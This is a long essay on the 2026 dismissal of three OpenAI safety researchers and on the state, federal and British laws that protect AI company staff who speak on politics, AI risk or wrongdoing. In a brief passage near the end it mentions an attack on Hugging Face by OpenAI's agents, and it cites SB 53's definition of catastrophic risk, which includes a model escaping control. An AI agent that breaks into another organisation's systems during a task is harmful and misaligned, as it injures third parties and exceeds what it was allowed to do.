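The dismissals grew out of a leak inquiry, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, of the leak and wanted to see the three's chats with him on the messaging app Signal. The investigators found that some of the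 researchers had set messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI first said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later alleged a pattern of misconduct. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

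OpenAI gave its fullest statement on 9 October, and Financial Express reprinted it in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said they generally kept employment matters private, that they forgave good-faith mistakes, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

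The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and each answered the reason that OpenAI had given them.

- Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, so Korbak also had a work reason to talk to him.
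- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He said that he had shared a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt only after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, and had first removed company secrets.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She said that she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

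Korbak, Wang and Balesni added in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) that the company had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. They also denied being The Information's source. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it or which written rules it believes they broke. It also has not explained what the problem was, if it was not Wang's access to the inbox. The company may have told the researchers more in private than they have reported, though they say it put nothing in writing.

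Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that giving three people different, weak reasons at simultaneous meetings makes the reasons look like pretexts. This is some evidence of pretext, but one leak inquiry could also uncover three different breaches, and a company might well act on them together. The researchers' work fits both explanations. They were among the staff who pressed OpenAI hardest on safety, which would give it a motive to remove them, but they also dealt with outsiders unusually often, which gave them more chances to break its rules on information.

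The researchers have apparently made no legal claim, but 20 House Democrats questioned Altman about the dispute on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, but the claims described in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* concern how it tested its models, not how it treated its staff.

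Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Clearer rules might help. Anthropic, for example, agreed in October to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model design. The three had asked OpenAI to spell out how its employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI announced its own programme for outside evaluators in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

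### Pretext and selective enforcement

When an employer gives a false reason for a dismissal, the employee may never be able to prove it was false, because the company holds most of the evidence. A former employee can usually demand documents only by bringing a legal claim, and an at-will employee must first allege that the dismissal was for a reason the law forbids. Many employment contracts also require disputes to go to private arbitration, where the public may learn nothing about them.

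An employer with a good reason for dismissing someone also has trouble showing it. If OpenAI published its evidence, it might reveal the information it was trying to protect or expose itself to a defamation claim. Zvi acknowledges that a company in this position may have legal and ethical reasons to say little. He adds that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company told him exactly what he had done, and that this made OpenAI look worse.

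Aschenbrenner's case also shows how selective enforcement might work. Zvi summarises his account in *OpenAI #8*, and OpenAI had not replied to it more than a week after he gave it. According to Aschenbrenner, he wrote a memo criticising the company's security and sent it to the board after a serious incident. OpenAI reprimanded him and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. It settled on a leak, although he says that the document contained nothing confidential and that sharing it was normal practice there. If he is right, OpenAI enforced a rule against him that it did not apply to others.

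When many people break a rule in their daily work, managers can choose whom to punish. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. OpenAI has not said whether it has disciplined anyone else for using them with outside contacts, which would matter a great deal if many of its staff did so. Vague speech rules would carry the same risk. If staff had a duty to be "balanced", a company could punish an engineer who called for stricter laws and ignore one who said such laws would threaten innovation.

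### Executives and outsiders

Subordinates rarely discipline a chief executive, and even a dismissal by the board may not last. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, reportedly because directors believed he had misled them. Transformer reports that 95% of staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he was back as chief executive within days. An investigation later concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Staff may have been defending a leader they trusted, but many also held shares whose value depended on the company surviving. Few researchers could count on similar support from colleagues if they were dismissed.

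Outsiders have no direct power over how a company enforces its code. They are not parties to the employment contract, so they cannot sue to have someone punished or reinstated. Members of Congress can send questions, as the House Democrats did, but they need a committee's subpoena to compel answers. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI whether it followed the rules against retaliation that it imposes on its suppliers. OpenAI can enforce those rules through its dealings with suppliers, but the senators had no contract with OpenAI that would let them do the same.

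## Employment laws that limit rules on political activity and opinion

Several US states make an exception to at-will employment for political activity. California's is one of the broadest, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. If one of them ordered its researchers to be impartial about AI regulation, the researchers might be able to challenge the order in court. Staff in New York and London have different and mostly weaker protection.

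Much depends on location. Suppose a safety researcher uses her own phone one evening to post on X that legislators should pass a bill requiring outside tests of AI models. She states that she speaks only for herself, and she reveals nothing confidential. Her employer is lobbying against the bill, and her manager tells her to delete the post.

### California's ban on controlling employees' politics

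California's *Labor Code section 1101* (1937) bars employers from making or enforcing any rule or policy that prevents employees from taking part in politics or running for office. It also bars rules that tend to "control or direct the political activities or affiliations of employees". Section 1102 forbids employers to threaten employees with dismissal to make them adopt or abandon a political position.

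Neither section defines political activity, but the California Supreme Court read the term broadly in *Gay Law Students Assn. v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1979). The plaintiffs alleged that a telephone company refused to hire or promote people who were openly gay. Justice Tobriner wrote for a 4–3 majority that the law covered supporting a candidate or a cause and taking some action to persuade others to accept it, and was not limited to party politics. The court decided that campaigning for gay rights met this test and allowed the claim to go ahead.

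A public appeal to pass a bill should easily count as political activity under California employment law. In *Lockheed Aircraft Corporation v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (1946), the California Supreme Court relied on a dictionary that defined "political" to include efforts to influence public policy. In 2023, a federal judge held that a single tweet could count as political, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Grant Napear, a Sacramento sports radio host, had tweeted "ALL LIVES MATTER" in answer to a question about Black Lives Matter.

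### Who can sue in California

In Lockheed, 18 former employees said the aircraft maker had dismissed them under rules that controlled their politics. The California Supreme Court held that section 1101 is part of every employment contract, so an employee can sue for damages when the employer violates it.

Employees more often claim wrongful termination in violation of public policy, according to *Let's talk politics* (Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks, 2024), a guide for employees' lawyers. This claim can bring compensation for lost pay and emotional distress, and punitive damages, but does not by itself entitle the employee to recover legal fees. An employee may also be able to sue for civil penalties under the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which does provide for fees, or ask a court to block an unlawful policy.

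The state's Labor Commissioner can also pursue reinstatement, back pay and a penalty of up to $10,000 for the employee. If the employer acted within 90 days of the political activity, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Violations are crimes too. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2026) lists a maximum fine of $5,000 for a corporation, which would not deter a large AI company, but an individual can be jailed for up to a year.

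The law covers penalties short of dismissal. California's attorney general concluded in 1986 that any reduction in an employee's status or benefits could count as a loss of employment (Van de Kamp and Kempsky, *Opinion No. 85-404*). On that view, a company would risk breaking the law if it withheld a researcher's bonus or left her out of a share sale because of her politics. Courts give such opinions weight but do not have to follow them.

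Contractors have less protection. In *Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication* (2003), Justice Perluss noted that several California courts had refused to let independent contractors claim wrongful termination. The Supreme Court has suggested that job applicants may be covered.

These statutes are enforced from outside the company, but they limit its code rather than uphold it. They give legislators and members of the public no right to complain that a researcher's posts are one-sided.

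### When the employer has a non-political reason

An employee usually has to show that the employer acted for a political reason. David Couch, who won a seat on the Kern County Board of Supervisors in 2012, failed to show this after Morgan Stanley dismissed him as a financial adviser. The firm had approved his plan to run before he joined. He later told the firm that the post paid $100,000 a year and took 35 hours a week, 25 of them during business hours. Morgan Stanley told him to choose between the jobs, and dismissed him in January 2013 after he took office without giving up either.

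Couch lost in *Couch v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Inc.* (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges followed two state appeals court decisions that required a political motive, and found that Morgan Stanley had dismissed him because he could not do two full-time jobs. The federal trial judge in the Eastern District of California had noted in *Couch v. Morgan Stanley & Co, Inc., et al* (2015) that the firm let him serve on a city council for more than five years, and that dismissing him solely because it disliked his politics would have been illegal.

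Many ordinary company rules should therefore be lawful in California. An AI company can require staff to do their work, protect its secrets and avoid using its equipment for campaigns. Meta's rule that employees need approval before they run for office resembles Morgan Stanley's. Meta could probably refuse approval because a campaign would leave the employee no time for the job, but not because it disliked the employee's platform.

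An impartiality rule would be much harder to defend. Section 1101 protects employees' participation in politics, and a ban on taking sides prevents it whichever side they prefer. The trial judge in Couch accepted that a rule with a legitimate, non-political purpose may restrict politics as a side effect, but restricting political speech would be the main purpose of an impartiality rule. The company could argue that it treated both sides alike by silencing a bill's supporters and opponents, and Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks think that a neutral policy might survive for this reason. No court appears to have ruled on an impartiality rule at an AI company.

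The company might reply that its real purpose was to protect its reputation. *Testify or be silent* (Homampour, 2025) lists reputational damage among the legitimate reasons for dismissal. Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester* warns that employers may discipline staff whose political activity significantly disrupts the business. If customers left because of a researcher's post, the company would have a commercial reason to act. If the post only made the bill harder to defeat, the company's commercial reason would also be political. It is unclear how California's highest court would treat such a mixed motive.

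### The deleted post in California

The researcher would have a strong claim if the company dismissed her for refusing to delete the post. The company's lobbying would be evidence that it objected to her politics.

She would have more trouble if it only gave the order. Section 1102 requires a threat to her job, although a court might infer one from a manager's instruction. Section 1101 requires a rule or policy, and *Politics in a California Workplace* (Kelley and Torres, 2024) reports that some courts expect the employee to identify it. The policy does not have to be in writing. In *Nava v. Safeway* (2013), an employee tore down a Pride Month poster and told managers that he objected to the politics behind it. A state appeals court held that Safeway could dismiss him for destroying the poster, but not for his views on same-sex marriage. The court reasoned that if Safeway dismissed him for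 his views, it had in effect announced that it would not tolerate them.

If the researcher deletes the post and nothing else happens, she has lost no pay, so she can claim little in damages. She could still ask for an injunction or penalties, but few people would sue their employer over one post. In practice, the law probably protects her better from being fired than from being made to delete a post.

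### New York and Connecticut

New York protects a much shorter list of activities. Section 201-d of its Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Discrimination against the engagement in certain activities*, 2023) covers running for public office, campaigning for a candidate, and fundraising for a candidate, party or political advocacy group. It protects these activities only when the employee does them outside working hours, away from the workplace and without the employer's equipment.

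Supporting a bill is not on the list, so a New York employer could probably order the researcher to delete her post and dismiss her if she refused. If she had instead asked her followers to donate to a group campaigning for the bill, the law might protect her. This is odd, because the fundraising appeal could do more to help the bill pass.

In the New York State Senate's text of the law, the phrase "political matters", which includes legislation and regulation, appears only in the part that lets staff refuse to attend meetings or listen to messages about the employer's political opinions. The researcher could therefore skip a company meeting about why the bill was bad, but that provision would give her no right to argue for the bill in public. An article in the National Law Review suggests more broadly that the law expressly protects "political matters".

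Even a listed activity loses protection if it creates a material conflict with the employer's trade secrets or another "business interest". An AI company might use this exception against an employee who campaigned for Alex Bores, because his RAISE Act regulates such companies. Courts do not appear to have decided whether the exception applies to AI staff in this way. If they accepted the argument, staff would lose protection in the campaigns where their employer had most reason to silence them. The law also excludes professional journalists, and it lets some people with individual contracts for unique services agree to limits on their off-duty activities. A company might try to use such a contract with a famous researcher or a chief executive.

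In New York, an employee can sue for damages or a court order. The state's attorney general can also seek an order and a penalty of $300 for a first violation and $500 for each later one.

Connecticut protects opinions more directly. Under section 31-51q of its statutes, employees can sue an employer that disciplines or dismisses them for exercising free-speech rights under the US or state constitution. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Cotto v. United Technologies* (1999) that the law covers private employees, who in other states have no First Amendment claim against their employer. *Public Act No. 22-24* (2022) extended the law to threats of discipline. If the researcher's manager threatened her with a warning unless she deleted the post, she could sue over the threat itself.

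The employer has a defence if the speech substantially interferes with the employee's work or working relationship with the employer. A company would find this hard to show for one polite post by a researcher, but easier for a lobbyist who publicly contradicted the case she was making to legislators. Speech that is part of a person's job also has less protection, as Pullman & Comley's *Emerging Questions for Connecticut's Employee Free Speech Statute* explains. However, the state's Supreme Court held in *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015) that Connecticut's constitution protects some speech of this kind, including reports of serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. That could help someone whose job is to study dangerous AI systems. None of the leading AI developers is based in Connecticut, so the law matters here mainly as a model for other states.

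### Britain: political opinion and protected belief

Google DeepMind is based in London, where no statute generally forbids a private employer to control its staff's politics. Two narrower protections apply instead.

Employees in Great Britain generally need two years' service before they can bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. But they can claim from their first day if the main reason for dismissal relates to their political opinions or affiliation. Parliament added this exception in 2013, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Arthur Redfearn, a driver whose employer dismissed him after he won a council seat for the far-right British National Party. The exception removes only the service requirement, so a tribunal must still decide whether the employer had a fair reason and acted reasonably.

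The other protection is the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination because of religion or philosophical belief. It has no qualifying period and can apply to penalties short of dismissal. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that the 2003 regulations on belief discrimination, which the Act later replaced, could protect a man who believed that humanity was heading for catastrophic climate change and had a moral duty to prevent it. The tribunal said that the belief must be genuine, concern a weighty aspect of human life, and be serious and coherent enough to deserve respect in a democratic society. An opinion based on the present state of the evidence was not enough.

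Many AI researchers would struggle to meet that last condition. Someone who puts the risk of human extinction at 10%, and would change the figure after reading a better paper, seems to hold an unprotected opinion. Someone who believes it is wrong to build machines humans cannot control has a better case, because this is a moral conviction like the one in Grainger. No British appeal court appears to have decided whether either view qualifies. Even someone with a protected belief would have to show that their support for a particular bill was closely connected to it.

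The leading case on dismissal for expressing a protected belief is *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025). The secondary school dismissed Kristie Higgs, who worked in pastoral care, after a parent complained about Facebook posts she had shared criticising teaching about same-sex relationships and gender identity. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may not dismiss someone merely because the employer or a third party objects to a protected belief the person has expressed. The employer may act if the person expressed the belief in an objectionable way, but its response must be proportionate. Relevant factors include the content and tone of the statement, its likely audience, whether the person made clear that the views were their own, and the effect on other people and the employer's business.

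Higgs won because the court found her dismissal disproportionate, even though the school had some reason to object to the offensive language in the posts. Others had written much of that language, few people would have thought she was speaking for the school, and nobody had shown that her views affected how she treated pupils.

If Google DeepMind told the researcher in the example to delete her post, whether the order was lawful would depend on the company's reason. An order issued because the company disliked a protected belief would be direct discrimination, however mild the penalty. If the post had insulted colleagues, the company could probably justify asking her to remove it more easily than it could justify dismissing her. The company might also argue that publicly opposing its lobbying position was objectionable in itself. Under Higgs, that argument is unlikely to succeed when the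 real objection is to the belief, but no appeal court seems to have considered it in a dispute about an employer's lobbying.

If the researcher's view is only an opinion, she probably has no useful claim against an order to delete the post unless she loses her job over it. She might still have a claim for breach of contract. In *Smith v Trafford Housing Trust* (2012), the trust demoted a housing manager for commenting on Facebook that allowing gay weddings in churches was "an equality too far". The High Court held that the demotion broke his contract, because no reasonable reader would have thought he spoke for the trust. He won less than £100 because the contract entitled him to his old pay only for a short notice period.

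### Political cause or company business

Supporting or opposing a bill is clearly political. Much of what AI staff write is harder to classify, because the same sentence may concern public policy, a scientific forecast and the employer's plans. Evan Hubinger, for example, published a forecast of the risk of extinction. In California, he could argue that publishing it promoted the cause of regulation, especially during a national debate. His employer could answer that he had not asked anyone to support anything.

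A demand that the company slow down is harder to classify as political. Lockheed connected politics with government, and the company would argue that its release schedule is a business decision. But the campaign in Gay Law Students was aimed partly at private employers, including the telephone company itself, and the court still treated it as political. A researcher who called on all AI companies to pause could rely on that precedent. Someone who complained only that her own team's deadline was too short would have a much weaker argument, although other laws may protect staff who act together or report dangers. No reported California decision appears to settle whether calls for AI companies to slow down count as political activity.

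If a post mixes these subjects, the employer can also say that it objected to a sentence about an unreleased model rather than to the politics around it. That reason would be lawful if true, and the employee would have the usual difficulty proving it was a pretext.

### Policy staff and executives

A company can tell its lobbyists what to argue at work. Similarly, California courts allow a newspaper to dismiss a reporter whose articles break its editorial standards. In Ali, however, a newspaper's part-owner allegedly dismissed a columnist to placate a congresswoman he had criticised on a radio show. The court held that the columnist could take his claim to trial if he was an employee, because he had spoken outside his work for the paper.

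In *Napear v. Bonneville International Corporation* (2026), decided on 3 September, the Ninth Circuit shifted the law in employers' favour by holding that sections 1101 and 1102 of the California Labor Code do not protect political speech in a professional capacity. Bonneville had dismissed Napear, a radio host, two days after he tweeted from an account named after his show. His contract included a policy under which Bonneville claimed ownership of personal posts that used his "celebrity persona". The judges concluded that even his supposedly personal tweet was part of his professional role.

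AI companies might copy that policy for staff with large followings. A contract could state that anything a well-known researcher writes about AI affects the company's reputation and therefore counts as work. This would weaken the California law considerably, since the company could narrow what counts as an employee's private life by redefining her job. The ruling in Napear is not that broad, because Napear's job was to be a public personality, and most researchers' jobs are not. The ruling is also not binding precedent, and the Ninth Circuit acknowledged it was predicting what the California Supreme Court would decide. A state court could refuse to let a contract take away a right that the Legislature gave to all employees.

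Companies may also have a constitutional argument. In *Grant Napear v. Bonneville International Corporation* (2025), a case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the trial judge ruled that Bonneville's own free-speech rights allowed it to choose who hosted its show. The appeals court did not decide this issue. The argument would suit an AI company that removed its chief spokesperson, but it would be much less convincing if the company removed an engineer who never speaks on its behalf.

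Policy staff who disagree with their employer in their own time fall between these cases. Suppose an OpenAI lobbyist opposed a bill at work and campaigned for it in the evenings. OpenAI could argue that legislators would no longer believe her at work, which is a reason related to her performance, while she could argue that it was punishing her for her politics. Both might be true, and Couch does not resolve the dispute because the employer's objection there had nothing to do with the employee's opinions.

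Chief executives are usually employees, so sections 1101 and 1102 can protect them from their boards. An executive's essay about AI regulation would probably count as professional speech under Napear, particularly if it committed the company to something. A donation from personal funds is more clearly private. If OpenAI's board barred Greg Brockman from giving his own money to Leading the Future, he could argue that the board was preventing him from taking part in politics. He could make a similar argument if the board required him to get its approval for such gifts.

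Even a duty to disclose political gifts might be open to challenge. Van de Kamp and Kempsky reasoned that an employer may not pressure staff to declare a political affiliation they would rather keep private. Their opinion concerned employees who feared dismissal, and a court might treat a disclosure rule for a few executives differently, especially for gifts already in public filings. A board would face less legal risk if it required executives to disclose their shareholdings, or barred an executive who was funding a campaign over a bill from making company decisions about that bill, because those rules govern financial interests and company work rather than the executive's own politics.

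## Legal protection for joint statements and safety warnings

State laws protect some AI staff who campaign as individuals. A federal labour law may protect staff anywhere in the US who speak together about their working conditions, and whistleblower laws may protect those who report a danger or a crime. But labour law protects speech about work more strongly than speech about the public interest, and most whistleblower laws cover reports to an authority but not posts on X.

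### Three joint statements

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

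In March 2026 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, a competitor. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. The employees argued that the label would discourage open debate about the risks of AI.

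The largest of the three was "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition for government help in pacing AI development. Dario Amodei signed it alongside ordinary employees.

No company appears to have punished anyone for signing these statements. A company can hardly dismiss hundreds of researchers at once, or discipline an engineer for signing the same petition as her chief executive. A group of five would be easier to punish and would depend much more on the law.

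### When federal law protects group action

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". They have this right with or without a union, according to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act.

An employee who suffers retaliation has six months to file a charge with the Board, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay but cannot fine it. She cannot sue under section 7 herself. The Board's general counsel decides whether to prosecute, and nobody can appeal a refusal, as Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) explains.

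Legal protection for joint statements can depend on which agency has jurisdiction over the employer. In 2022 SpaceX dismissed several employees who had circulated an open letter criticising Elon Musk's public behaviour. The general counsel's office of the National Labor Relations Board accused the company in January 2024 of breaking the law. It dropped the case in early 2026, after another agency concluded that SpaceX came under a separate labour law for railways and airlines. Staff at xAI, which is part of SpaceX, may therefore be unable to bring complaints to the Board.

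Where the Act does apply, it protects only concerted activity. Signing a letter with colleagues clearly qualifies. A lone post counts only if its author is speaking for other employees or trying to get them to act together. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts prompted colleagues to speak, but that alone would not have made the posts concerted. The Board took a broader view of concerted activity in *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), but a federal appeals court set aside part of that decision in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB*.

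The activity must also relate to employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a Texas paper company had stopped staff from handing out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and urged them to lobby against a state "right-to-work" measure. The Supreme Court held that section 7 covered the newsletter, because employees may appeal to legislators to improve their conditions and may support employees of other companies. But the Court added that the link to working conditions can become too weak for the law to protect the activity.

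Even speech clearly linked to working conditions can lose protection if it is disloyal. The leading case is *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard* after the broadcaster involved. During a contract dispute, the station's technicians distributed handbills that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal. Staff may criticise an employer's product in public, but they are much safer if they explain how the criticism relates to their own working conditions and avoid knowingly or recklessly false claims.

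Some courts hold that workers can lose legal protection by attacking their employer's product, even as part of a labour dispute. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis put up posters suggesting that customers might eat food made by sick staff, because staff had no paid sick leave. The posters mentioned the labour dispute, but a federal appeals court held in *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017) that the attack on the product was disloyal enough to lose protection. An open letter warning that a company's AI model could kill people is a far more damaging attack on a product than those posters were.

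### Is AI safety a working condition?

The closest precedents come from health care and transport, where staff often warn about dangers to other people. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline to report excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board held that section 7 did not protect the call, because the nurses were concerned about the residents and not about their own working conditions. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers wrote to a school committee that was about to change contractors. The Board protected drivers whose letters mainly concerned their pay and working conditions, but not those who wrote mainly about the safety and quality of the service.

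Oddly, these decisions give nurses more protection when they complain that the heat is making them ill than when they complain that it is endangering their patients. By the same reasoning, AI researchers have more protection when they write that a rushed release is forcing them to work all weekend than when they write that it might cause a disaster.

The Right to Warn letter has a stronger claim to legal protection than the other two joint statements. It asked companies to change the agreements that staff sign and the way they treat staff who complain, both of which are terms of employment. Its warnings about AI explained why the signatories wanted those changes.

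"Pacing the Frontier" has a weaker claim to protection because it asks to slow AI for humanity's sake, which looks more like the nurses' call about their patients. Its supporters could argue that automated AI development threatens researchers' own jobs and that *Eastex* lets them ask the government for help, which would be a good argument if the petition had been about jobs. The Board could distinguish the petition from the nurses' call because AI researchers would also be victims of a catastrophe, but that reasoning would turn almost any political cause into a working condition.

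The March brief has the weakest claim to Section 7 protection. Section 7 lets employees support workers at other companies, and it can cover statements in court. But the signatories were mainly helping Anthropic, rather than its workers, in a dispute over military contracts. Signatories in California would probably have a better argument under the state's law on political activity.

A joint letter about public safety policy alone is probably too far removed from working conditions to be legally protected. Staff can strengthen their position by including demands about their own work, such as time to finish safety tests or freedom to refuse dangerous assignments, and by explaining in the letter how the policy is connected to that work.

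Section 7 usually does not protect senior staff. The Act excludes supervisors, whom it defines as people with authority to use independent judgment in actions such as hiring, disciplining or responsibly directing other employees. It also excludes independent contractors, and the Supreme Court has excluded managers who help set company policy. Jeff Dean would almost certainly have no protection, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, probably wouldn't either. Section 7 is therefore most useful to junior researchers, whose warnings tend to attract less attention.

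### The Board's test for workplace rules

An employee can also challenge a rule before the company has punished anyone under it. Under the current test, from *Stericycle* (2023), a rule is presumptively unlawful if an employee who depends on her job could reasonably read it as discouraging activity that section 7 protects. The employer can rebut that presumption by showing that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule would not serve. SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, gives the example of a broad ban on negative comments about the company, which might stop staff from discussing their pay.

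An instruction to "be balanced when discussing AI safety" might fail this test because a researcher could read it as forbidding a joint complaint about understaffed safety teams. A company could probably fix this by stating that the rule does not apply when staff discuss their working conditions. The test therefore mainly restricts impartiality rules that are badly drafted.

*Stericycle* may not last long. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked the Board to overturn it in a case involving Honeywell. The Board traditionally changes precedent only with three votes, and Republicans gained their third in August 2026. On 23 September they used those votes to make it easier to discipline staff for abusive language during protected activity, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026). *Stericycle* was still binding in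 late November, and regional offices have instructions to apply it until the Board decides otherwise.

Carey also wants to overturn *McLaren Macomb* (2023), which held that merely offering employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can break the law. That decision would apply to exit agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024, at least for employees who were not supervisors. If the Board reverses it, AI companies will have more freedom to offer severance in exchange for silence from employees covered by section 7.

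### Who may receive a warning

Whistleblower law can protect staff who act alone and raise problems unrelated to their own working conditions, but only if it covers the person making the disclosure, the recipient and the type of problem.

| Law | Who can use it | What the warning must concern | Recipients it protects | Does it protect a public post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | No |
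| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees | A breach of law | Government bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible breach of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Employees of listed companies and of some contractors | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | No |
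| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Company channels and public authorities | Yes, under strict conditions |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employers, regulators and sometimes others | Yes, under strict conditions |

### California's two whistleblower laws

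SB 53 is the most specific to AI. It protects only those employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, records that late amendments removed contractors from the bill. A red-teamer on a temporary contract, hired to test whether a company's model will help build a weapon, therefore has no protection under this law. Coxon probably would have had none either, because he worked on pretraining.

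The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

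The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how high this threshold is. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw the attack and warned a government body, and find it unclear whether existing law would have protected her. Under SB 53 she would have to argue that the same weakness could cause far greater harm, because a warning that the agents might break into another company's systems would not be enough. That argument might succeed, but an employee would want more certainty before risking her job.

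SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside safety groups, so discussing a danger with METR or Redwood Research would not by itself have protected the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Large developers must also let covered staff report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month on any investigation. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, which protects the employee and the company's secrets, but the public may never learn of the warning.

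If a developer retaliates, a covered employee can sue, ask for a court order and recover legal fees. The law also forbids developers from making rules or contracts that prevent these reports, so a court could refuse to enforce such a rule in a conduct code even if the employee had signed the code.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every job and sets no minimum for the size of the harm. But the employee must reasonably believe that the information discloses a breach of federal, state or local law, not just a danger.

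SB 53 and section 1102.5 may protect AI company staff better together than either does alone. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish and forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A pretraining researcher who tells the attorney general that her company skipped a test it had promised is reporting a breach of law, so section 1102.5 should protect her even though SB 53's own whistleblower provisions do not. The strength of this protection will depend on how specific the companies' frameworks are.

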